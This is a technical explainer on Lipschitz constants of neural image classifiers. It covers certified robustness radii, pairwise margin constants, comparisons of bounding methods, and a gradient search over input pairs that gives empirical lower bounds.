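# Empirical lower bounds on the Lipschitz constants of neural classifiers

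## Lipschitz constants and robust classification

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the fastest rate at which its output can change as its input changes. For a neural network that classifies images, this rate determines how large a change to an image is guaranteed to leave the network's prediction the same. Computing the constant exactly is NP-hard, which in practice rules it out for large networks, so researchers find upper and lower bounds instead. They derive an upper bound from a proof about the whole network. To get an empirical lower bound, they search for pairs of inputs between which the network's scores change steeply and take the steepest rate of change they find.

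### Classifiers and adversarial perturbations

A neural classifier takes a list $x$ of $n$ numbers as input and computes one score for each of $m$ classes. The score $f_i(x)$ is called the logit of class $i$, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest logit. For an image, the input numbers are pixel brightness values, usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. With only two classes, a single score $f(x)$ is enough, and its sign determines the predicted class.

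An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to an input that changes the prediction. Szegedy and colleagues named the resulting inputs "adversarial examples" in 2014. They were also the first to bound a network's Lipschitz constant in order to explain these examples, which they did by calculating a limit on how much each layer could amplify a change. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) survey the work that followed.

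Adversarial perturbations take little computation to find, but random noise rarely produces one unless the noise is large. Testing a network on noisy images therefore reveals little about its worst case. Testing it against known attacks is better, but, as Brau and colleagues recount, many defences that withstood existing attacks later failed against stronger or better-tuned ones. These failures are the main reason for wanting a proof of robustness.

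A proof needs a precise meaning for "small". The usual choice is the $\ell_2$ norm, the ordinary Euclidean length of the perturbation $z$:

$$\|z\|_2=\sqrt{z_1^2+z_2^2+\dots+z_n^2}.$$

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits 28 pixels square, changing every pixel by 0.05 gives a perturbation of norm 1.4, as does changing sixteen pixels by 0.35. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, tested their classifiers at norms of 0.3 and 1.58 on MNIST, and at 36/255, or about 0.14, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. A perturbation of norm 0.14 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by less than one step of the usual 256-level brightness scale.

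A classifier is robust at $x$ with radius $\epsilon$ if it makes the same prediction at every input within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. Certifying the prediction means proving this. A robust prediction can still be wrong. If a classifier mistakes a 7 for a 1, a certificate for that prediction guarantees that it also predicts 1 for every input within distance $\epsilon$.

### The constant and the radius it guarantees

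Take a single score $f$ and any two different inputs $x$ and $x'$. The difference quotient is the change in the score divided by the distance between the inputs. The Lipschitz constant $K$ is the supremum of these quotients, meaning the smallest number that none of them exceeds:

$$K=\sup_{x\neq x'}\frac{|f(x)-f(x')|}{\|x-x'\|_2}.$$

Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, write the same definition as an inequality: $K$ is the smallest $L$ for which $|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\,\|x-x'\|_2$ holds for every pair of inputs. The definition applies only to the scores, because the predicted class changes abruptly at a decision boundary and no finite $L$ can satisfy the inequality there.

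Suppose a two-class classifier gives an input the score 3, and the Lipschitz constant of the score is 2. Moving the input by a distance $d$ lowers the score by at most $2d$, so if $d$ is less than 1.5, the score stays positive and the prediction, which depends only on the score's sign, does not change. In general, the prediction is robust with radius $\epsilon$ whenever $|f(x)|>\epsilon K$. With more than two classes, the same reasoning applies to the difference between two logits, which has its own Lipschitz constant.

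The radius of 1.5 is a guarantee, but the nearest input with a different prediction may well be farther away. It is exactly 1.5 away only if the score falls at the full rate of 2 all the way to zero. The constant reflects only the function's steepest slope, and the function may be much flatter near this input, in which case the constant understates how robust the prediction is.

A high score does not guarantee robustness without a known Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues plotted the outputs of two networks around one CIFAR-10 image. A standard ResNet-56, a 56-layer image classifier, put the winning logit 10.2 above the next highest, but this lead vanished within a distance of about 0.07. The other network was built so that its lead could shrink at a rate of at most $\sqrt2$. It certified a radius of about 0.24 on the same image, which implies a lead of only about 0.34. This lead is about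 thirty times smaller than the ResNet's, but it guarantees the classification over a larger distance because its rate of decline has a known limit.

### Global and local constants

The definition above covers all pairs of inputs, so it gives the global constant. To certify one prediction at $x_0$ with radius $\epsilon$, it is enough to know how fast the score can change inside the ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x_0$. The local constant is the supremum of the difference quotients over pairs inside that ball. It cannot exceed the global constant, since it is taken over fewer pairs, and it may be far smaller.

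The function $f(x)=x^2$ has no finite global Lipschitz constant, because its difference quotient between $x$ and $x'$ is $|x+x'|$, which grows without limit. Within distance 1 of the point 3, however, its local constant is 8. Self-attention, the core operation of the transformer networks behind language models, also has no finite constant over unrestricted inputs. Luo and colleagues report finite bounds for it on any ball, but these grow with the size of the input and the length of the sequence. A statement about "the Lipschitz constant of a transformer" therefore means little unless it specifies a region or concerns a transformer without the standard attention layer.

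A local constant can certify robustness only within the ball where it holds, because the function may be steeper outside. If the score is 3 and the local constant on a ball of radius 2 is 1, dividing the score by the constant gives 3, but the certified radius is only 2.

Local constants can give larger certificates, but they must be computed separately for every input. A bound on the global constant is computed once, after training, and certifying a new input then takes almost no computation beyond running the network. Leino and colleagues proved that, in principle, a function can certify the same points using its global constant. Take a finite set of inputs, all certified with radius $\epsilon$ using their local constants. Any two of them with different predictions must lie more than $2\epsilon$ apart, because otherwise their midpoint would have to receive both predictions. One can then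 draw a boundary halfway between the differently classified points and define a new score as the distance to that boundary, divided by $\epsilon$, with a sign for the class. This score has a global constant of at most $1/\epsilon$ and certifies every point in the set. The theorem establishes only that such a function exists, and Leino and colleagues concede that training a network may not find anything like it.

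### Lower bounds, upper bounds and estimates

It is much easier to prove a lower bound on a Lipschitz constant than an upper bound. The sigmoid function $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, a common component of neural networks, is a simple example. It rises from 0.881 to 0.953 between $t=2$ and $t=3$, a difference quotient of about 0.07, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 0.07. The pair $-0.1$ and $0.1$ gives a much better lower bound of 0.2498. But testing more pairs can never prove that the constant is at most 0.25, because an untried pair might be steeper.

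An upper bound needs an argument that covers all pairs of inputs at once. The argument for the sigmoid is short. Its slope at any point is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, and two numbers that add up to 1 never have a product above 1/4, so the constant is exactly 1/4. Luo and colleagues point out that earlier literature had given it as 1, which is a valid upper bound but four times too large. There is no such short argument for a deep network, and there the upper and lower bounds differ.

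Three kinds of number thus appear in the literature, sometimes under the same name:

- An empirical lower bound is the largest difference quotient, or the largest slope, that someone has actually found. Apart from rounding error in the arithmetic, the true constant is at least this large.
- A certified upper bound is a number that someone has proved to be at least as large as the constant.
- An estimate is a number meant to lie near the constant, with no guarantee as to which side. CLEVER, a method that samples slopes around an input and extrapolates to the steepest, produces estimates.

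Only an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant can certify a prediction. In the earlier example, the score is 3 and the true constant is 2, so the prediction is safe within a radius of 1.5. An upper bound of 4 gives a radius of 0.75, which is safe but half as large as it could be. Dividing by an observed quotient of 1 gives a radius of 3, although the score may already reach zero at 1.5. Even an estimate of 1.9, which is only 5 per cent too low, produces a false certificate. It gives a radius of 1.58, but a perturbation of norm 1.55 could change the prediction.

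This mistake can go unnoticed in a certifier. Many certifiers calculate how much each layer can amplify its input with the power method, an iterative procedure whose estimates approach the true value from below. Brau and colleagues warn that if the procedure stops early, its estimate is too small, and a program that treats it as an upper bound will certify radii that are too large.

### What a lower bound is for

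A lower bound cannot certify anything, but it shows how far an upper bound could still be tightened. If a proof gives an upper bound of 10 and a search finds a pair of inputs with quotient 8, no proof can bring the bound below 8, and no radius computed from the constant can grow by more than a quarter. Leino and colleagues used lower bounds to test the upper bounds on their GloRo Nets, networks whose training loss includes their own global upper bound and penalises predictions that the bound cannot certify. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) likewise compares a lower bound from sampled inputs with several upper bounds for MNIST networks.

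The inference is weaker when the two bounds are far apart. If the search had found only 0.1, we couldn't tell from the bounds alone whether the upper bound was a hundred times too large or the search had missed the steep regions.

Refuting a false upper bound requires no such interpretation, because a single pair with a larger quotient is enough. Pauli and colleagues refuted bounds from LipSDP, a method that Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019 for computing upper bounds by semidefinite programming. They built a network with one input, one output and two hidden units whose output closely follows a cosine curve. For this network, arbitrarily small upper bounds satisfy the conditions of LipSDP's most accurate variant. Yet the network's output is about 1.02 at the input 0 and about −0.03 at the input $\pi/2$, so the constant is at least 0.67. Pauli and colleagues traced the error to a faulty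 lemma and kept the more restricted variants of the method.

A bug in the code can also produce a false bound, even when the mathematics is sound. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found such a bug in the published GloRo program. They trained an MNIST classifier with no protection against perturbations, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer while doubling those of the last. These changes leave the true Lipschitz constants essentially the same, but the program computed constants that were far too small. It then reported a verified robust accuracy (the share of test images both correctly classified and certified) of 98.42 per cent at radius 1.58. The best GloRo Net that Leino and colleagues had trained for this radius reached 62.8 per cent.

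Tobler and colleagues then found adversarial examples within the radius for 8,682 of the test images that the program had certified. Each of these images forms a steep pair with its adversarial example. The program certifies an image only if the winning logit exceeds every other logit by more than $\epsilon$ times the computed constant, and at the adversarial example some other logit is at least as large. The difference between those two logits has therefore changed by more than $\epsilon$ times the computed constant over a distance of at most $\epsilon$, so the difference quotient exceeds the computed constant.

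Lower bounds are also useful for comparing networks that have no useful upper bound. For networks with only ordinary training, the upper bound obtained by multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants is typically so large that it certifies almost nothing, and it may not show that one network is far steeper than another. A search for large difference quotients can still detect the difference. In the ResNet-56 example above, a lead of 10.2 disappears within a distance of 0.07, which gives a difference quotient of about 146 around a single photograph. Transformers with standard attention have no global Lipschitz constant, so they can only be compared within a bounded region.

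Such comparisons suggest which network has the larger Lipschitz constant but do not prove it. If a search finds a quotient of 146 in one network and 20 in another, the second may still have the larger constant, at a point the search missed. The ranking is more reliable when both networks were searched with the same method and effort, and less reliable when they differ so much in size or architecture that one is harder to search.

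## The margin Lipschitz constant between two classes

A classifier with several classes changes its prediction when another logit overtakes the highest one. Its robustness therefore depends on how fast the difference between two logits can change. For classes $i$ and $j$ this difference is the margin, $g_{ij}(x)=f_j(x)-f_i(x)$, which is positive wherever class $j$ leads class $i$. The margin Lipschitz constant $K_{ij}$ is the Lipschitz constant of this function:

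$$K_{ij}=\sup_{x\neq x'}\frac{|g_{ij}(x)-g_{ij}(x')|}{\|x-x'\|_2}.$$

Swapping the two classes only reverses the sign of the margin, so $K_{ij}=K_{ji}$.

The literature uses the name loosely. Leino and colleagues title a definition "Margin Lipschitz Constant", but it only gives the condition for a number $K^*_{ij}$ to be an upper bound on the constant. When they later describe the search for lower bounds, they call $K^*_{ij}$ itself the margin Lipschitz constant. The distinction matters because their networks certify predictions with upper bounds on the supremum $K_{ij}$, while a search finds lower bounds on it.

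### The certificate

Suppose the classifier predicts class $j$ at $x$, and $j$ leads every other class $i$ by more than $\epsilon K_{ij}$. Then no perturbation of norm $\epsilon$ or less changes the prediction. To prove this, take any input $x'$ within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ and any other class $i$. By the definition of $K_{ij}$, the margin changes between $x$ and $x'$ by at most $K_{ij}\|x-x'\|_2$, which is at most $\epsilon K_{ij}$. Hence

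$$g_{ij}(x')\;\ge\; g_{ij}(x)-\epsilon K_{ij}\;>\;0,$$

and class $j$ still leads class $i$ at $x'$. The argument works for every other class, so $j$ has the highest logit at $x'$ and the prediction stays the same.

As with a single score, the proof still works if we replace $K_{ij}$ with a certified upper bound on it, or with the margin's local Lipschitz constant on the ball of radius $\epsilon$.

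Solving the condition for $\epsilon$ gives the certified radius, which Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, use both to train and to evaluate their networks:

$$r(x)=\min_{i\neq j}\frac{g_{ij}(x)}{K_{ij}}.$$

The class with the second-highest logit does not always determine this minimum. Suppose a classifier gives an image the logits 5 for cat, 4 for dog and 2 for ship. If the cat–dog constant is 0.5, the dog logit cannot equal the cat logit at any distance below 2. If the cat–ship constant is 3, the ship logit might equal the cat logit at a distance of 1, even though the cat–ship margin is much larger. The certified radius is then 1.

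Leino and colleagues build the test into the network as one extra output, equal to the largest value of $f_i(x)+\epsilon K^*_{ij}$ over the classes $i$ other than the predicted class $j$. The network certifies the input if and only if $f_j(x)$ is larger than this output.

### Two coarser bounds

Many certifiers use a constant that is easier to compute. One option is to bound each logit separately. Let $K_i$ be the Lipschitz constant of $f_i$ alone. If the input moves by a distance $d$, the leading logit $f_j$ falls by at most $K_jd$ and its rival $f_i$ rises by at most $K_id$, so

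$$K_{ij}\le K_i+K_j.$$

The basic version of the GloRo Net uses this sum. The sum is safe, but it assumes that a single perturbation can lower one logit and raise the other, each at its maximum rate.

Another option is to treat all the logits as one vector and use its Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits the Euclidean length of the change in that vector. If $f_j$ changes by $a$ and $f_i$ by $b$, the vector's change has length at least $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. The margin changes by $a-b$, and

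$$(a-b)^2=2(a^2+b^2)-(a+b)^2\le 2(a^2+b^2).$$

The margin therefore changes by at most $\sqrt2$ times the length of the change in the logit vector, which gives $K_{ij}\le\sqrt2\,L$. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, use this bound to certify a prediction by dividing its lead over the runner-up by $\sqrt2L$. The bound also explains why, when a network's logit vector has constant 1, the lead can shrink at a rate of up to $\sqrt2$, the rate in the CIFAR-10 example above. The bound is exact only if the two logits can move at equal speed in opposite directions while the others stay still.

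Neither of these two upper bounds on $K_{ij}$ is always smaller than the other. If ten logits are all the same function with Lipschitz constant 1, every margin is zero, so every $K_{ij}$ is zero. The bound from the separate logits is then 2, while the bound from the whole vector is $\sqrt2\times\sqrt{10}$, or about 4.5.

### A linear example

Two linear logits show how much the coarser bounds can lose. Let $f_j(x)=u\cdot x$ and $f_i(x)=v\cdot x$, where $u$ and $v$ are weight vectors of length 1. The margin is $(u-v)\cdot x$. It changes fastest when the input moves in the direction of $u-v$, and its rate of change there is the length of that vector, so

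$$K_{ij}=\|u-v\|_2=\sqrt{2-2\,u\cdot v}.$$

Each logit alone has constant 1 whatever the angle between $u$ and $v$, and the vector of the two logits has constant $\sqrt{1+|u\cdot v|}$.

| Weight vectors | $K_{ij}$ | $K_i+K_j$ | $\sqrt2\,L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Orthogonal | $\sqrt2$ | 2 | $\sqrt2$ |
| Opposite | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When the vectors are equal, the two logits always change by the same amount. Adding a positive constant to one logit then makes it larger than the other at every input, so no perturbation can reverse their order, but both coarser bounds still give 2.

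Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) point out in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* that for linear classifiers, the certificate with $K_{ij}$ gives the exact distance to the nearest tie. Take the weight vectors $u=(1,0)$ and $v=(0,1)$ and the input $(3,1)$. The margin is 2 and the constant is $\sqrt2$, so the certified radius is $\sqrt2$. The nearest input where the logits tie is $(2,2)$, which is also $\sqrt2$ away. Using $K_i+K_j$ instead would certify a radius of only 1. If the inputs are pixel values between 0 and 1, the nearest tie may lie outside that range, in which case the nearest valid image with a different prediction is farther away than the certified radius.

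Hein and Andriushchenko also observe that adding the same function to every logit leaves all the margins unchanged. The added function can make each logit, and the logit vector as a whole, arbitrarily steep without affecting any $K_{ij}$. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, also depends only on differences between logits, so ordinary training does not directly keep this shared function small.

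### Row differences in the last layer

In a deep network the constant is harder to find, but the last layer is usually linear, and there the same subtraction works. Let $h(x)$ be the output of all the earlier layers, and let the last layer compute $f_i(x)=w_i\cdot h(x)+b_i$, where $w_i$ is row $i$ of its weight matrix and $b_i$ is a fixed offset. Then

$$g_{ij}(x)=(w_j-w_i)\cdot h(x)+(b_j-b_i).$$

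The offsets add the same amount to the margin at every input, so they drop out of any difference quotient. If $L_h$ is a certified upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of $h$, obtained for example by multiplying the constants of the earlier layers, it follows that

$$K_{ij}\le\|w_j-w_i\|_2\,L_h.$$

Tsuzuku and colleagues used this version in their experiments. Bounding the two logits separately with the same $L_h$ gives $(\|w_i\|_2+\|w_j\|_2)L_h$, which is never smaller and is often much larger. For the rows $(3,4)$ and $(3,3)$, the difference has length 1, while the rows' lengths sum to about 9.2.

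The row-difference bound can still be far too large even if $L_h$ is exact, because the output $h$ of the earlier layers may change much more slowly in the direction of $w_j-w_i$ than its maximum rate $L_h$. If $h$ changes quickly only at right angles to $w_j-w_i$, the margin hardly changes.

### Differences between gradients

Hein and Andriushchenko derived the same certificate from gradients, in a form that applies to a ball around one input. The gradient $\nabla f_i(x)$ is the vector of slopes of logit $i$ with respect to each input number, and the gradient of the margin is $\nabla f_j-\nabla f_i$. For a smooth classifier, the change in the margin between $x$ and $x+\delta$ is the integral of the margin's slope along the straight line between them. At each point, this slope is at most the length of the margin's gradient. The margin therefore changes by at most $\|\delta\|_2$ times the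 greatest length that $\nabla f_j-\nabla f_i$ reaches on the line.

They call the greatest length over a ball of radius $R$ around $x$ the local cross-Lipschitz constant. Their theorem guarantees the prediction within the radius

$$\max_{R>0}\;\min\left\{R,\;\min_{i\neq j}\frac{g_{ij}(x)}{\max_{\|y-x\|_2\le R}\|\nabla f_j(y)-\nabla f_i(y)\|_2}\right\}.$$

The radius $R$ appears twice because the constant holds only inside the ball. A larger ball allows a larger guarantee but may also contain steeper regions. Suppose there is one rival class, with a margin of 3. If the local constant is 2 for $R=1$, the quotient is 1.5, but the guarantee is limited to the ball's radius, 1. If the constant is 2.5 for $R=1.2$, the guarantee is 1.2. If it is 3 for $R=2$, the guarantee falls to 1.

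Bounding the two logits separately gives a poorer bound because it adds the lengths of their gradients. The length of $\nabla f_j-\nabla f_i$ is at most that sum, and it can be much smaller because two long, similar gradients nearly cancel in the subtraction. Hein and Andriushchenko penalised the squared length of this difference during training, for every pair of classes, at the training images. The penalty does not directly constrain the slopes between those images, so a small penalty does not bound $K_{ij}$.

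They then measured the gain from restricting the constant to a ball, using networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. For each test image, they computed one radius from an upper bound on the local constant and another from the global row-difference bound. The global radius averaged 69 per cent of the local one on MNIST for a network trained without regularisation, and 13 per cent on CIFAR-10 for a network trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training. They concluded that global constants would be too coarse to be useful for deep networks. That is fair for networks trained in the ordinary way, but GloRo Nets later certified large shares of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets with global bounds.

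### Pairwise bounds from LipLT

Fazlyab and colleagues measured the benefit of using a separate constant for each pair of classes in deeper networks. Their method, LipLT, computes certified upper bounds that are never larger than the product of the layers' constants. It uses the fact that common activation functions never decrease. The ReLU, for instance, returns positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so its slope is always between 0 and 1. Subtracting half the input leaves a function whose slope is between −1/2 and 1/2, so its Lipschitz constant is only 1/2. The subtracted half is linear, so LipLT can combine it exactly with the layers on either side.

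To bound a margin, LipLT replaces the last layer with a difference of two rows. For a network with one hidden layer, first weight matrix $W_0$ and row difference $r=w_j-w_i$, the result is

$$K_{ij}\le\tfrac12\|rW_0\|_2+\tfrac12\|r\|_2\,\|W_0\|_2,$$

where $\|W_0\|_2$ is the largest factor by which $W_0$ can stretch a vector. The row-difference bound would be $\|r\|_2\|W_0\|_2$. LipLT improves on it whenever $r$ does not line up with the direction that $W_0$ stretches most, because the first term is then smaller.

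The following table gives the average upper bounds over all pairs of classes that Fazlyab and colleagues report for three networks. Tiny-ImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Test set | Bounding method | $K_{ij}$ directly | $K_i+K_j$ | $\sqrt2\,L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Layer product | 266 | 1,285 | 2,760 |
| MNIST | LipLT | 64.1 | 213 | 420 |
| CIFAR-10 | Layer product | 93.5 | 132 | 140 |
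| CIFAR-10 | LipLT | 11.3 | 18.3 | 23.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Layer product | 314 | 486 | 2,057 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipLT | 9.5 | 14.8 | 60.4 |

When LipLT bounds the margin's Lipschitz constant directly, the average bound is about half of $\sqrt2L$ on CIFAR-10 and less than a sixth of it on MNIST and Tiny-ImageNet. This comparison somewhat favours the direct bounds, because the networks were trained with a loss that penalised large pairwise constants but not the other two.

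Fazlyab and colleagues ran a fairer test on CIFAR-10 by training a separate network with each kind of constant. At radius 36/255, verified robust accuracy was 64.2 per cent with pairwise constants, 63.2 per cent with $\sqrt2L$ and 56.5 per cent with $K_i+K_j$. They used a single fixed random seed, so the one-point difference between the first two could be chance. The poor result for $K_i+K_j$ is more surprising, because that constant is always smaller than $\sqrt2L$ in the table.

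The linear example suggests a possible explanation. A network can adapt to the bound it is trained with, and $\sqrt2L$ is exact for every pair at once if the logits have orthogonal weight vectors of equal length. The sum $K_i+K_j$ is exact only when the two weight vectors point in opposite directions. Three vectors cannot all be opposite to one another, so with three or more classes the sum must overestimate the margin Lipschitz constant for some pairs, however the network adapts.

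### The number of pairs

A classifier with $m$ classes has $m(m-1)/2$ margin constants: 45 for the ten classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10, 19,900 for the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet, and 499,500 for the 1,000 classes of standard ImageNet. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) extends Lipschitz-based certification to ImageNet.

Certifying a single prediction requires only the $m-1$ constants that involve the predicted class. Computing the constants for all pairs is also manageable with the row-difference bound, because the pairs share the same $L_h$ and differ only in the length of one vector. LipLT, however, has to pass each row difference back through every layer, and repeat this during training whenever the weights change. For Tiny-ImageNet, Fazlyab and colleagues therefore used LipLT for all layers but the last and row differences for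 the last one. They also suggest computing constants only for pairs of classes present in the current training batch. A batch of 128 images contains at most 128 classes, and so at most 8,128 pairs.

Searching separately for a lower bound on each of 499,500 constants would take far more computation. Leino and colleagues avoid this by including the choice of rival class in the search objective.

### Why a small constant does not show robustness

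Multiply every logit by the same positive number $c$. Their order stays the same at every input, so the classifier makes the same predictions and is exactly as robust as before. Every margin is now $c$ times as large, and so is every $K_{ij}$. The factor cancels in the certified radius:

$$\frac{c\,g_{ij}(x)}{c\,K_{ij}}=\frac{g_{ij}(x)}{K_{ij}}.$$

A network with a margin of 10 and a constant of 20 has a certified radius of 0.5 against the rival class. Dividing all its logits by 100 reduces the constant to 0.2 and the margin to 0.1, so the radius is still 0.5. One network's constant can thus be a hundred times smaller than another's without any gain in robustness. Ordinary training does not fix the scale, because once a network classifies its training images correctly, scaling up the logits lowers the cross-entropy loss further. This raises the constants without moving the decision boundaries.

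The constants also depend on the units of the input. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1, all distances become 255 times as large and the constants 255 times as small. The radius 36/255 becomes 36, and the same predictions remain certifiable.

A large certified radius is of little use if the classifier is inaccurate. A classifier that ignores its input has $K_{ij}=0$ for every pair and never changes its prediction. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that their training method favours such constant functions if the user asks for an extremely large radius. Verified robust accuracy accounts for this by counting only inputs that are also classified correctly.

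The ratio between a lower and an upper bound on the same $K_{ij}$ does not depend on the scale, since $c$ multiplies both bounds. The ratio can therefore be compared across networks even when their constants are not directly comparable.

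## Searching over pairs of inputs for a global lower bound

For any two inputs, the difference quotient of a margin and its gradient with respect to both inputs are easy to compute. A search can therefore start from any two images and use the gradient to change both in small steps that increase the quotient. Leino and colleagues used this search to obtain lower bounds for their GloRo Nets.

### The procedure

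For two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ and two classes $i$ and $j$, write the quotient as

$$q_{ij}(x_1,x_2)=\frac{|g_{ij}(x_1)-g_{ij}(x_2)|}{\|x_1-x_2\|_2}.$$

The search tries to solve

$$\max_{x_1,\,x_2}\;\max_{i\neq j}\;q_{ij}(x_1,x_2),\qquad\text{where } j \text{ is the class predicted at } x_1.$$

Leino and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Pick two random test images as $x_1$ and $x_2$.
2. Compute all the logits at both images. Let $j$ be the class predicted at $x_1$, and find the class $i$ with the largest quotient $q_{ij}$.
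3. Compute the gradient of this quotient with respect to each image, and move both images one step in the direction that increases it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the images have taken 7,500 steps.
5. Do all of this for 100 random starting pairs and report the largest value.

The search changes only the two images and keeps the network's weights fixed. Adam, a standard optimiser, sets the step size for each pixel using running averages of that pixel's past gradients.

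The paper does not specify whether the value for each run is the last quotient or the largest one found during the run. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson's published library, *gloro*, has a function that returns an upper bound for every pair of classes, but the library's documentation describes no search for lower bounds, so it does not resolve the question. Recording the largest quotient is better because it takes no extra passes through the network and can never give a smaller result than recording the last one.

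### Every quotient is a valid lower bound

By definition, no difference quotient of $g_{ij}$ exceeds $K_{ij}$, so the quotient of the random starting pair is as valid a lower bound as the quotient after 7,500 steps. In exact arithmetic, the bound holds even if the search is badly tuned and does not converge or find the steepest pair, although the bound is then weak.

Any pair of inputs gives a valid lower bound, so the bound still holds if the search stops early. In the calculation of an upper bound, by contrast, stopping the power method too early can produce false certificates. We can also try many step sizes and optimisers and keep only the best result. Such selection would bias the result in most experiments, but here it only brings the lower bound closer to the constant.

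However, a quotient applies only to the two classes it was computed for. If the search finds a quotient of 8 for the cat–ship margin, then the cat–ship constant is at least 8, and so is the largest of all the margin constants, but the cat–dog constant could still be 2.

### The gradient of the quotient

To see how the search moves the images, fix the two classes and write $g$ for their margin. Suppose that $g$ is larger at $x_1$ than at $x_2$; if not, reverse its sign. Let $r$ be the distance between the inputs and $u=(x_1-x_2)/r$ the vector of length 1 that points from $x_2$ to $x_1$. The quotient is then

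$$q=\frac{g(x_1)-g(x_2)}{r}.$$

When $x_1$ moves, the numerator changes according to the gradient $\nabla g(x_1)$, and the distance $r$ changes according to $u$. The quotient rule gives the gradient for $x_1$, and the same calculation gives the one for $x_2$:

$$\nabla_{x_1}q=\frac{\nabla g(x_1)-q\,u}{r},\qquad \nabla_{x_2}q=\frac{q\,u-\nabla g(x_2)}{r}.$$

The term $\nabla g(x_1)$ moves $x_1$ in a direction that increases the margin, while $-q\,u$ shortens the distance by moving $x_1$ towards $x_2$. The input $x_2$ moves in a direction that decreases the margin, and towards $x_1$.

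These two terms oppose each other along the line through the inputs. The quotient $q$ is the average slope of the margin between $x_2$ and $x_1$. If the slope at one end is below this average, the search moves that end inward to exclude the stretch that lowers the average. If the slope there is above the average, the search moves the end outward to include more of the steep part.

The gradient of the quotient is zero when $\nabla g(x_1)$ and $\nabla g(x_2)$ both equal $q\,u$. This can happen far from the steepest part of the function. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and is linear within each, so the gradient of a margin is constant within a region. The same is true of the GloRo Nets that use MinMax, an activation function that sorts numbers in pairs. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie in the same region, where the margin has gradient $a$, their quotient is $|a\cdot u|$, which cannot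 exceed the length of $a$. The search can raise the quotient to that length by rotating the pair until $u$ is parallel to $a$. It then stops, unless the rotation has moved one of the inputs into another region.

### An example with three slopes

Let $g$ be a margin that depends on a single number between 0 and 3. It rises with slope 1 from 0 to 1, with slope 3 from 1 to 2, and with slope 0.5 from 2 to 3. If $g(0)=0$, then $g(1)=1$, $g(2)=4$ and $g(3)=4.5$. The Lipschitz constant is 3.

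Start with the pair $(0,3)$. Its quotient is $4.5/3=1.5$. The slopes at the two ends are 1 and 0.5, both below this average, so both ends move inward. The gradient is $(1.5-1)/3=1/6$ at the left end and $(0.5-1.5)/3=-1/3$ at the right end, which therefore moves twice as fast at first. With very small steps in proportion to the gradient, the pair passes through these positions:

| Left end | Right end | Quotient |
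|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1.50 |
| 0.28 | 2.50 | 1.79 |
| 0.61 | 2 | 2.44 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.00 |

The right end stops at 2 because any farther left the slope would be 3, which is above the average, and the search would move it back to the right. The left end continues to 1. Both ends now lie on the steep part, the quotient is 3, and no further move can increase it.

If the search now starts from the pair $(0.2,0.8)$, both points lie where the slope is 1, so the quotient is 1 and its gradient is zero. Gradient steps will never move this pair, although the function is three times as steep just beyond 1. The value 1 is a valid lower bound, but only a third of the constant.

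The search moves both ends because fixing one can lower the largest quotient it finds. For the same function, if the left end had to stay at 0, the largest quotient would be only $4/2=2$, with the right end at 2. An adversarial attack is restricted in this way because it changes one image while the original stays fixed. The pairs that attacks produce can still test an upper bound, and *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses attacks for this purpose on networks that assign a class to every pixel.

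### Starting points and restarts

The search from $(0.2,0.8)$ got stuck because the two points were too close together to span more than one slope. If we instead choose both points at random between 0 and 3, they both land in the first interval with probability 1/9, and both in the last with probability 1/9. The search reaches a quotient of 3 from every other pair, so a random start succeeds with probability 7/9. If we choose one point at random and put the other within 0.1 of it, the search succeeds only about a third of the time.

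Restarts help because only one has to succeed. In the example, the chance that five independent random starts all fail is $(2/9)^5$, or about 0.05 per cent. For a real network, nobody knows the share $p$ of starting pairs from which the search reaches the steepest region. The chance that 100 starts all miss it is $(1-p)^{100}$, which is about 0.6 per cent if $p$ is 5 per cent, 37 per cent if $p$ is 1 per cent, and 90 per cent if $p$ is 0.1 per cent. A hundred restarts are therefore usually enough unless very few starting pairs lead to the steepest region.

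Two random test images are a sensible starting pair. They usually lie far apart, in different linear regions. With ten equally common classes, they also belong to different classes nine times out of ten. When they do, and the network classifies both correctly, the line between them crosses a decision boundary. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) gives a two-dimensional example in which the network was steepest near the decision boundary.

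For a GloRo Net, such a pair can give a substantial lower bound before the search has taken a single step. Suppose the network certifies $x_1$ as class $j$ and $x_2$ as class $i$, both with radius $\epsilon$, using the upper bound $K^*_{ij}$. Then $g_{ij}$ is above $\epsilon K^*_{ij}$ at $x_1$ and below $-\epsilon K^*_{ij}$ at $x_2$. It changes by more than $2\epsilon K^*_{ij}$ between them, so

$$\frac{q_{ij}(x_1,x_2)}{K^*_{ij}}>\frac{2\epsilon}{\|x_1-x_2\|_2}.$$

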